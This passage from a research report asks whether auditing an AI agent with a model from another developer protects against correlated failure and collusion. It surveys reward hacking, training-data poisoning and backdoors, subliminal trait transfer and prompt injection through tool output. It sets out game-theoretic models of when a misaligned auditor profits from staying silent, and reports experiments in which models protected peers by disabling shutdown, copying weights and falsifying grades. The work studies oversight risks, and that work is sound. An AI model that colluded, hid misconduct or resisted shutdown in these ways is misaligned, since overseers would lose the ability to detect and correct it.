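These studies measured errors on questions, résumés and forecasts, and none tested whether auditors from different developers miss the same bad transcripts. Checking work can also be easier than doing it. An auditor that could not have fixed the payroll program might still notice that the agent had rewritten a test. In that case, the auditor's errors could be less correlated with the agent's than the two systems' errors on exam questions would suggest.

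The experiment by Wang and colleagues on misleading cues suggests that different developers' models can have different strengths as auditors, but it also used multiple-choice questions, and most of the models in this research are well behind today's. Overseers need to know how much current models' mistakes overlap. Researchers could measure this by giving several developers' models the same labelled transcripts and publishing which problems each model misses. With three or more auditors, the results would also help to show whether adding auditors eventually stops reducing the number of missed problems.

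Even a correlation measured on a fixed set of transcripts would not be enough if the auditee were trying to avoid detection, because it could choose which faults to commit. Suppose two auditors both miss the same 1% of bad transcripts. An auditee that learned to recognise that 1% could misbehave only in those ways, and both auditors would then miss nearly all of its misbehaviour.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't measure the auditor's own aims. Two models can give the same wrong answer about chemistry but pursue quite different goals, or make different factual mistakes but share the goal of escaping supervision. So a correlation of 0.4 between wrong answers is not an estimate of how likely two developers' models are to be misaligned together.

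Correlation between two models' failures could make a large difference. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being seriously misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is one in 10,000. If the correlation were 0.4, it would be about one in 250, and if the correlation were 1, one in 100. Nobody has measured this correlation, and there are too few leading developers and known cases of serious misalignment to estimate it by counting. An estimate would instead have to start from what could make both models misaligned at once.

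## How could systems from different developers be subverted by the same cause?

An AI system is subverted when it no longer serves the people it is meant to serve, either because training left it misaligned or because someone tampered with it. A single cause can subvert two companies' systems if it acts on both, and that cause could be a training method, a piece of text, another model's output, a supplier, or a person with access to both companies. These causes act before the two systems meet, unlike the bad habits that agents can pick up from each other while working together.

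A common cause can make joint failure much more likely even if it rarely takes effect. Suppose a training method used by the whole industry has a 5% chance of being seriously flawed, and the flaw would give each developer's model a 20% chance of becoming misaligned. Each model then has a 1% chance of being misaligned (5% × 20%). The chance that both auditor and auditee are misaligned is one in 500 (5% × 20% × 20%), compared with one in 10,000 if the two risks were unrelated. An overseer who discovered that the auditee was misaligned would also have to raise the estimated chance that the auditor is too, from 1% to 20%.

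### Rewards that models can game

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens cheating, and this problem faces any developer that trains its models this way.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from four developers long tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. At all four companies, the model that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning took such shortcuts more often:

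| Developer | Less dominated by reinforcement learning | More dominated by it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.9% | o3: 11.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 13.9% |

The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. The DeepSeek pair is the cleanest comparison because both models share an architecture and initial training data. The table also shows that the same pressure affects models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated in 1.8% of runs on harder versions. Closing the loopholes cut the average cheating rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%.

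The main worry about a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks is that it will also behave differently elsewhere, since cheating on those tasks gives it no obvious reason to protect another model from its overseers. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such a model went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce this result with other developers' models.

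Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its overseers from introducing a system that could detect misalignment. A model willing to do that would be a poor auditor, even if it could read code well.

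*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports less consistent results with the open OLMo 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the researchers described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all the models still learned to cheat under most training settings, but their wider misalignment varied a lot. One OLMo model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of tests, while the larger GPT-OSS model barely changed after learning to exploit the described loopholes.

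Small differences in training can matter a great deal. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents. It expressed approval of reward hacking when asked, but later became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

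Separate development therefore only partly blocks this route. Two companies may set different tasks, close different loopholes and use different remedies. But if both adopted a remedy like those documents, both could end up with models that gave the right answers when asked about their values but behaved worse.

### Text that both companies collect

Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so the same page can end up in several companies' training data. In data poisoning, someone plants material in training data to change how a model behaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

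Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models to test how much planted text it takes to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to make models of every size write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, but planting 100 was not.

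Earlier work assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. In this experiment, the number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A second company therefore can't count on diluting planted text by training a bigger model on more data.

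If both companies kept the same planted documents in their training data, their models could acquire the same backdoor. The auditor reads the auditee's transcript, which would usually contain any trigger in the auditee's task. That trigger could then activate the auditor's backdoor too, and the audit might fail.

The study doesn't show that this would work against two leading developers. Its largest models were small by current standards, and writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than quietly excusing another system's misconduct. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Two companies may also filter their data differently, so one may remove text that the other keeps. Separate development helps to the extent that it leads to different data and filters, and companies rarely have any reason to compare these.

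Text can also make models misaligned when nobody intends it to. Golechha and colleagues trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing reward hacks, and two of the four became more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Such descriptions were far more concentrated in that training data than in anything a company would collect from the web, but public discussion of how AI systems cheat is available to every developer.

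### Learning from a competitor's model

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer questions or carry out tasks, then trains a "student" model on the results. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes several cases. In one, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

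On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

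The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

An auditor from another company may have learned from the system it audits. Z.ai built GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on output from OpenAI's models, the auditor was less independent of the attackers than an overseer might assume from their having different developers.

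### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model trained to imitate a teacher model's answers can pick up habits that are visible in them, as well as traits that nobody can see in the data. Researchers call the latter effect subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by telling a teacher model to love owls, asking it to continue lists of numbers, and training a student on only those numbers. The student often named the owl when asked about its favourite animal.

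This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains first and then adapts. It did not work when their base models differed, for example when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

Traits much more worrying than a love of owls can pass between models that share a base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never to prompts with male names. They also altered a teacher to always try to hack the chess program it was playing against. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The students acquired the traits only in part,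 and some experiments needed the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which outsiders usually can't get.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why a shared base matters so much. Shifting a model's internal numbers in a certain direction makes it favour owls. The same shift also makes number lists from a teacher model that favours owls slightly more predictable to the model, so training on those lists pushes the model in that direction. The direction differs between models, and when the researchers scored one model's lists with another model's direction, the shift less reliably made the lists more predictable.

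In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used very small models to test separately the things that two models can have in common. They compared each student with others trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the median rise in preference in those cases.

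| Student compared with teacher | Exceeded every comparison student | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Hidden transfer between different models was usually slight, but among student models with different starting parameters and a different order of data, the largest rise was 61 points. Using a separate base makes hidden transfer much weaker but does not rule it out.

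Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and called it fragile. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this depends on the amount of data. With about 25,800 number lists, a student that learned through the smallest add-on chose the teacher's animal 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a fully trained student. With far more lists, fully trained students acquired the preference too. The alleged distillation campaigns collected billions of tokens, so a shortage of data would not protect the companies behind them. But Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer through numbers between different base models.

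Companies distil answers, code and reasoning rather than lists of random numbers, and preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this happened even after filters had removed every answer that seemed to mention the preference. Later work found that people and AI judges could often still detect traces of the preference by reading the data. So a careful reader has some chance of catching the kind of transfer most likely to cross between companies.

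These results support using an auditor from a different developer, provided it also has a different base model. If a company adapts another developer's downloadable model, its model may be as exposed to this kind of transfer as one from the original developer. A single developer could also gain some of the protection by training two models from different starting points.

### Shared suppliers, tools and hosting

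Two models with nothing in common may still depend on the same equipment and services. Besides the underlying model and the safety filters, Ghanem and Al-Bander list adaptation data, tools and connectors, and hosting among the parts that an auditor and auditee can share. In their common-cause model, if the parts separately cause joint misses with probabilities γ₁, γ₂ and so on, then:

chance of at least one common cause = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

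Suppose the chance that one cause subverts both systems is 4% through a shared model, 0.5% through shared tools, 0.3% through shared filters and 0.2% through shared hosting. The total is about 5%. Switching to another developer's model but keeping the other parts would reduce it to 1%. These numbers are invented, so the example shows only where to look for shared causes.

A failure in a shared part may corrupt the information both systems receive without changing either system's aims. If one hosting company runs the auditee and stores its transcripts, an attacker who broke into it could alter the transcripts before any auditor read them. A shared connector could pass both systems the same false data. Text returned by a tool can also contain instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads it, and an auditor that reads the transcript will encounter those instructions too. Ghanem and Al-Bander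 argue that if such an attack works on the agent, it will tend to deceive an auditor from the same model family. An auditor from a different family might resist the attack but would still be exposed to it.

Suppliers can also affect the models themselves. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy examples for a later stage of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In their experiments on this stage, the number of planted examples again mattered more than the percentage. A contractor that worked for two developers could therefore pass the same backdoor to both, even if the companies built their models separately and shared no staff, code or web data.

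### People who tamper with both

Someone may subvert a model on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues describe models with secret loyalties, which behave well unless they find a subtle way to promote an agenda, such as a particular person's or government's interests. An auditor with such a loyalty could be accurate in every audit except the few that affected its agenda. Because these loyalties are hard to bring out and measure, the researchers used artificial stand-ins such as the French backdoor.

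If an employee gave one model a hidden loyalty and the company used that model's output to train an auditor built on the same base model, the auditor could inherit part of the loyalty, even from data that looked harmless. The employee might also have direct access to the auditor, or the company's leadership might have ordered the loyalty. A competitor's model would be out of reach in all three cases, so separate development probably protects most clearly here.

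An attacker could target both companies. If the attacker has a 30% chance of getting into each company and changing its model unnoticed, the chance of succeeding at both is 9%, as long as the two attempts are independent. They may not be independent, because the companies could use the same security software, or a government with legal power over both could order them to cooperate. Choosing developers in different countries would make such an order harder to enforce, though each government might still influence its own country's model.

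### How the routes compare

The table compares how the routes work but does not estimate their likelihood, because there is no known measurement of how often alignment failures coincide across developers.

| Route | Same model | Same developer, different models | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards that models can game | Affects both | Likely to affect both if they trained on similar tasks | Can affect both, but results vary with each company's training |
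| Shared or planted text | Affects both | Likely to affect both if they share data | Can affect both if each company collects and keeps the text |
| Traits hidden in another model's output | Affects both | Strong if one learned from the other and they share a base | Usually weak with different bases, though readable traits can still pass |
| Shared suppliers, tools and hosting | Exposes both | Usually exposes both | Exposes both wherever they use the same service |
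| Tampering by a company's own people | One act affects both | The same people may be able to reach both | Needs people inside both companies |
| An outside attacker or a state | One break-in is enough | One break-in may be enough | Usually needs two break-ins, or power over both companies |

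## Would two misaligned systems have reason to collude?

Even if one of these routes, or two unrelated ones, has left both the auditor and the auditee misaligned, the audit could still work. An auditor with unwanted aims does not automatically gain from protecting another system, and it might do better by exposing a rival. Theorists have argued for years about what such an auditor would do, mostly with superintelligence in mind (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). But their arguments depend on conditions that an overseer can look for in an audit today.

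### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticized as ill-founded the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would collude against their users, making it pointless to have one check another. He considered question-answering systems that might lie to further their own aims, and asked what several of them would need to lie together successfully. He listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposite ones that disrupt it, and in 2022 he added limits on communication.

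The table lists Drexler's six disruptive conditions. The last column, added for this report, covers whether an auditor from another developer would supply each one.

| Condition | How it disrupts collusion | Does a second developer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | More systems have to take part | No, because one outside auditor is still one auditor |
| Sensitivity to defectors | A single honest report ruins the plan | No, this depends on how people act on reports |
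| Diversity | Systems with different histories or opposed objectives have less in common | Partly, through different training |
| Constrained communication | Systems can't easily make arrangements | No, this depends on how people connect them |
| One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe | Nobody can repay loyalty or punish betrayal | No, this depends on memory and access to records |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | No system can be sure what the others know or expect | Partly, if the models learned different things |

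Drexler argues that developers would want most of these conditions anyway. Competing systems produce better answers, and varied critics find more mistakes. Developers also normally use a fixed model that keeps no memory of its previous job, and give it only the information the current job needs. An auditor that starts afresh with every transcript cannot develop a tacit agreement over time with the agent it audits.

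None of this requires weak systems. Drexler later stressed that his design separates roles such as planning, reporting and auditing, and that a large, very capable model could fill any of them. In his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, AI models compete to propose and criticise plans, but people choose among the plans.

He also addresses the worst case, in which every system is clever enough to work out that others like it exist. He argues that such systems would also work out that some of the others are unlike them, including judges and competitors set up to catch them, and would then see that lying together was too risky.

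Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But a company can't conclude from his argument that its own audit resists collusion. Some of the conditions for resisting it are also hard to meet. For example, a model trained on much of the public web knows a lot about how companies test and monitor AI, even if its instructions don't mention any of it.

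Having many AI systems offers little protection against collusion when the systems are alike. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found none that warned a human. The agents ran on the same or similar models and could write to each other freely, both of which make collusion easier.

### Why different goals may not keep systems apart

Yudkowsky (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In his example, people ask one system to design a new technology and another to make sure the design is safe. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips.

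1. The designer produces a design that would give it control.
2. It commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through.
3. The checker works out from the designer's code that the commitment is genuine.
4. The checker approves the design, because half the universe holds far more paperclips than it would get by objecting.

The designer never has to learn what the checker wants, but the argument depends on step 3, which Yudkowsky says is beyond a human-level intelligence, so he thinks people can't join such deals. When he and Drexler debated this online later that year, Yudkowsky added that people who could read an AI's intentions that well wouldn't need to set several AIs against each other, because they could bargain with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

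He also argued that systems can gain from cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites. Suppose people will shut down two systems unless the systems act together, and the systems agree to toss a coin for control if they win. A system that values control at 100, and both shutdown and the other's victory at 0, values the coin toss at 50, so it would take the deal. The deal is worthless only to a system that dislikes the other's victory as much as it values its own (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0). Two systems that each want everything for themselves don't have opposite goals in this sense, even though they are rivals.

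Developers could try to give two systems opposing goals by training one to attack the other's work. Yudkowsky doubts that developers have nearly enough control over a model's goals to make two systems' goals exactly opposite. Partly opposed goals could still help, because the auditor would gain less from the auditee's success.

An alliance between rival systems could fail because, once people no longer supervise either one, the stronger could break the deal and take everything. The weaker one might therefore do better by siding with people, as long as they can offer it something and it believes them. Yudkowsky's answer is step 3, since a system that can verify its partner's commitment needn't fear betrayal.

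Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems, built with current methods, might fail to cooperate. He and Drexler disagreed about whether such systems could do anything useful enough before someone built stronger ones. Drexler thought they could help to design and test defences. Yudkowsky replied that systems meant to catch each other's lies have to be good at reasoning about deception, and that he would rather build an AI that never thinks about other minds. This is a drawback of AI auditing, because an auditor that understands how agents fool audits is better equipped to help an agent fool one.

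The two positions are closer than they sound, because Drexler describes arrangements that make collusion hard, while Yudkowsky describes a level of ability at which he thinks no arrangement would prevent it. Present auditors are probably well short of step 3, since even Anthropic's translations of a model's activations sometimes contain false details. But a misaligned auditor could collude without proof that the other system will keep its side of a bargain, as long as it expects to benefit from staying silent.

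### Pairs and designed groups

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, takes a middle view. The post, by the researcher David Dalrymple under the name davidad, is an early draft of a plan for building a powerful AI system out of separate parts. Drexler's arguments persuade davidad that collusion can be made very unlikely, but only with careful design and large groups of systems. For two systems in an unconstrained contest, such as a debate, davidad sides with Yudkowsky and thinks the chance of collusion "probably converges toward 1" as they become more intelligent.

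An ordinary audit, with one auditor and one auditee, is closer to the pair, and it remains a pair if a company replaces its own auditor with a competitor's. On this view, the company would do better to add several checkers and restrict what they can learn about each other. The checkers would have to be really different, though, since Kohli's panel of nine judges was only about as useful as two independent ones.

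davidad would also give AI systems jobs in which cheating can waste time but can't produce a wrong result. For example, an AI can suggest where to look for a proof that a plan is safe, while a conventional program checks every step. If the AI cheats, the program may find no proof, but it won't accept a false one. The payroll company could do something similar by running the original 40 tests from a copy that the agent can't edit. The rounding error would then show up even if the auditor said nothing. Most of what auditors look for, such as an intention to deceive, has no test of this kind.

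Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, puts more of his hope in training. A developer can reward the auditee for answers that people rate highly, and reward the auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. The developer can also make several auditors compete, so that each does well only by finding faults the others missed. If the auditors differ enough that none can predict the rest, an auditor that doesn't report a fault it finds risks losing the reward to another that does.

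Karnofsky warns that an auditor might serve its own unintended aims best by not telling people about the most important problems. He suggests using varied groups of auditors, including some with deliberately limited abilities, so that a powerful system would have to deceive people and several kinds of AI at once. He fears that AI systems will eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless.

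*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) gives a reason not to make the auditor too different from the system it audits. An AI that thinks like the system it is watching may notice openings for deception that people would miss. METR's investigators may have benefited from this when GPT-5.6 Sol read the shorthand of similar agents. But the same similarity could also help the two systems collude.

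### What silence is worth to the auditor

A made-up example shows how these considerations combine. A misaligned auditee has taken a step towards freeing AI systems from supervision. A misaligned auditor has noticed and can either report it or keep quiet. Success is worth 100 points to the auditee. If the plan fails after the auditor has kept quiet, the auditor loses 20 points, perhaps because people retrain it. Let q be the chance that the plan succeeds if the auditor keeps quiet, and s the share of the gain that the auditor gets by its own standards. Then:

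value of silence = q × s × 100 − (1 − q) × 20

Suppose reporting is worth R to the auditor, and s is the share of the benefit from successful collusion that it expects to receive. If the auditor is a copy of the auditee with identical goals, it gets the full benefit whichever of them ends up in control, so s = 1. An unrelated auditor with different goals might expect half, so s = 0.5.

| Chance of success | Silence pays a copy | Silence pays a stranger |
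|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 4 | −6 |
| q = 0.6 | 52 | 22 |

If reporting is worth nothing (R = 0), the auditor keeps quiet whenever the figure is positive. The copy keeps quiet whether or not the plan is likely to work. The stranger reports if the plan is unlikely to work but keeps quiet if it will probably work, and in that case its different goals don't help the overseer.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of success above which silence pays better than reporting:

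q > (20 + R) ÷ (100 × s + 20)

With R = 0, this is 17% for the copy and 29% for the stranger, so different goals change the auditor's decision only if it estimates the plan's chance of success at between those two figures. If reporting is worth 20 points, the range is twice as wide, from 33% to 57%. A reward for reporting and an auditor with different goals therefore have a greater effect together than either has alone.

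The stranger's share isn't fixed, because the auditee could offer more. The more likely the plan looks to succeed, the smaller the share the stranger would need to keep quiet. With R = 0, it would want over 80% of the gain at q = 0.2, but just over 13% at q = 0.6.

An auditor also has less reason to collude when it gains little by doing so. Hiding one rewritten payroll test would not free either system. If hiding it is worth one point to the auditor, and the auditor loses 20 points if caught, then even a copy that is 90% sure of getting away with it should expect to lose by keeping quiet (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1). A calculating auditor would report the test, and might earn some trust by doing so. An auditor's good record on minor offences is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a serious one. The calculation changes if two systems meet repeatedly, since each could then overlook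 the other's small offences in return for the same favour later.

### What changes when another developer builds the auditor

Separate development should usually lower s, because different training makes identical goals less likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A copy's only goal may be a high score on its own task, in which case another copy's escape does nothing for that goal and s is close to 0. But models from two different companies might share the goal of reducing monitoring of AI systems in general. Both would benefit fully from less monitoring, so s could be close to 1 for them too.

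Whether the same developer built both systems also affects how well each can predict the other, and the auditee is at the greater disadvantage. The auditor reads the transcript afterwards, often including the auditee's reasoning, so it can learn a lot about the auditee even if they have different developers. The auditee has to decide whether to misbehave before it knows what the auditor will do. If the auditor is a copy of the auditee, the auditee can use what it would do in that position as a guide.

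Suppose the plan works 60% of the time if the auditor keeps quiet and never works if it reports, and the auditee loses 20 points as well if the plan fails. An auditee that counts the whole 100 as its own gain should go ahead if it thinks the auditor is at least 28% likely to keep quiet. If it has to give half to an unfamiliar auditor, that threshold rises to 48%, and it will probably have less confidence that a stranger will keep quiet. An unfamiliar auditor can therefore deter misbehaviour even if it would have covered it up.

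This advantage can wear off. If the auditee trains or works under the same outside auditor for a long time, it may learn what that auditor lets through. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest rotating the overseeing systems, as some regulators rotate staff who might become too close to an industry.

To collude without communicating, two systems need a common signal, meaning a feature of the situation that leads each to expect the same behaviour from the other. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents adapted from one base model are more likely to share such expectations, and they recommend mixing architectures, training methods and providers. They cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents, and more varied ones, reduced collusion among language models. Having a different developer build the auditor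 makes common signals less likely but can't rule them out, because the public text available to both companies includes published arguments that AI systems should be expected to cooperate against people.

An example with a larger group shows why davidad wants more than a pair. Suppose the plan requires all five auditors to keep quiet, and works 60% of the time if they do.

| Five auditors | Silence pays each auditor |
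|---|---|
| Copies with identical goals that all decide alike | 52 |
| Strangers, each certain that the others will keep quiet | 2 |
| Strangers, each 80% sure of every other one | −11 |

The strangers do worse partly because they and the auditee have to split the gain six ways, while the copies don't have to split it. In the last row, the chance that the other four all keep quiet is 41% (0.8⁴), so the plan's overall chance of success falls to about 25%. These figures assume the strangers decide independently. If one argument for silence would persuade all of them, their case is closer to the second row.

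Using an auditor from a different developer does not change the other factors in the decision to collude. Escaping supervision is worth as much as before, and failure is just as bad. The plan is no weaker, unless the new auditor is better at finding the rest of it. Overseers themselves have to change the penalty for staying silent and the reward for reporting.

### Paying the auditor to report

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and supply evidence escapes punishment, and later ones get smaller reductions. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. As Idowu and colleagues recount, MAN escaped its entire fine of around €1.2 billion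 because it had revealed the cartel. Some American programmes pay individual whistleblowers a share of the fines.

In the example with one auditor, such a reward raises R, the value of reporting. If the plan has a 60% chance of success, R has to exceed 52 points for a copy to report, but only 22 for a stranger. When several systems are involved, a leniency programme also lowers q, the plan's chance of success, because each system has to allow for the chance that another will report.

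Idowu and colleagues describe several versions for AI agents. A platform could grant immunity to the first agent that breaks with the others and hands over its logs. It could pay a bounty to an agent whose report about another turns out to be right, or run separate agents that only watch. They also describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) for programs that set prices. The operator guarantees the income of the first program to cut its price, but pays only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, the programs race to be first and prices fall at once, so the operator never has to pay.

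The truck maker MAN reported its cartel and avoided a €1.2 billion fine, but it is much less clear what a misaligned auditor would want in return for reporting. Reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, rather than compensating the auditor. At best, rewarding reports could produce an auditor that reports from habit, without considering whether to stay silent. But a misaligned auditor's training has already gone partly wrong, and it may have learned to report only the offences it expects people to find anyway.

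A promise can influence a finished system only if the system wants something that people can provide and believes they will provide it. People have good reason not to grant leniency, because a company whose auditor admits to having covered for other agents will want to retrain or withdraw it, which may be what the auditor hoped to avoid by confessing. Idowu and colleagues add that developers can copy, modify or reset an agent very easily, so it's unclear which later system would receive a reward or a punishment.

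Karnofsky's longer essay proposes a way to find out whether an AI will act on an offer. The developer puts it in a virtual environment that it could seize control of but is not capable enough to escape. The developer commits to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut the system down, whatever it does, and not to penalise a takeover in training. An AI that wants control can take some now, or it can give that up and behave well in the hope that some future AI will reward it. If it takes over, the developer learns something important. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since the AI might be aligned, might not believe the offer, or might be willing to wait.

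*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that Karnofsky's tools are too similar to human institutions, few of which have reduced the risk of human extinction. The truck cartel supports this objection somewhat, because leniency exposed it only after it had run for a long time.

Some problems are specific to AI. Leniency depends on the parties knowing that they are colluding, but an agent may have learned to collude without recognizing it. An auditor that has adopted the auditee's point of view, as METR's seems to have done, has nothing to confess. Agents could also take turns offending and reporting each other to collect the rewards. Restrictions on communication, one of Drexler's safeguards, could stop an agent from reporting unless people give it a way to contact them directly.

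False reports are a further risk. Suppose an auditor gains 10 points for a confirmed report and loses F points for a false one. If it is trying to maximize its points, it should report whenever the chance that it is right exceeds F ÷ (10 + F). With no penalty, it should report everything. With a penalty of 5, it should report only what is at least 33% likely to be bad. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, only 14% of flags were correct, so that penalty would suppress most of the useful flags along with the false alarms. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold to 9%, so the auditor would still report flags of that quality, but people would have more to check.

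People also have to be able to tell which reports are right. Karnofsky compares an overseer to an eight-year-old who asks one adult whether another is lying, and then has to judge the argument between them. A bounty works better than leniency here because the auditor can point to evidence without having to confess to anything. The payroll company could pay for a report that the agent rewrote a test at step 612, since anyone can check the transcript. It would have much more trouble deciding whether to pay for a report that the agent had meant to deceive.

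## Have AI systems been seen protecting one another, and does the developer matter?

In experiments, current models sometimes protect one another, without the elaborate bargains that Yudkowsky describes. It is much less clear whether they protect models made by their own developer more than other models, because few researchers have varied the developer of both the protecting model and the protected one.

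### When an honest grade would shut a model down

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues gave eight models from six developers tasks in which following the instructions would shut down another AI system, the peer. Nobody asked the models to protect it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned of their relationship with the peer from documents they read while working.

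Two of the tasks resemble an audit. In one, the model scores 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if its score is too low. The researchers chose answers that deserve to fail. In the other, the model grades a year of financial results that show steady losses, and an honest grade triggers the peer's shutdown. In some runs of a variant of the scoring task, the researchers tell the model that people are monitoring it, to test whether it grades honestly only in those runs.

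All eight models misbehaved to protect a peer model, including by giving misleading answers, switching off the shutdown mechanism, and copying the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server. Rates of misbehavior reached 99% for peers with a good record of cooperation. That is the highest rate, so it isn't an estimate of how often an auditor would inflate a grade.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the core experiments with five of the eight models. The peer had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, based on how well it had worked with the model before. The models favoured the peer in their evaluations at every level of trust, and more so at higher levels. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, so the size of the effect is less reliable than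 its direction.

One of the replication's experiments counts against interpreting these results as loyalty between AI systems. The researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the employee and protection of the AI did not differ significantly. A general reluctance to cause harm would explain this better. Some Claude models openly refused the task, on the grounds that shutting down the peer was unethical.

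Role-play may also contribute. When a file describes a trusted colleague whose survival depends on the next grade, the model may simply continue it as a story about loyalty. Role-play is less able to explain why models protect peers with bad records. Misunderstanding of the instructions is unlikely, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgment of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

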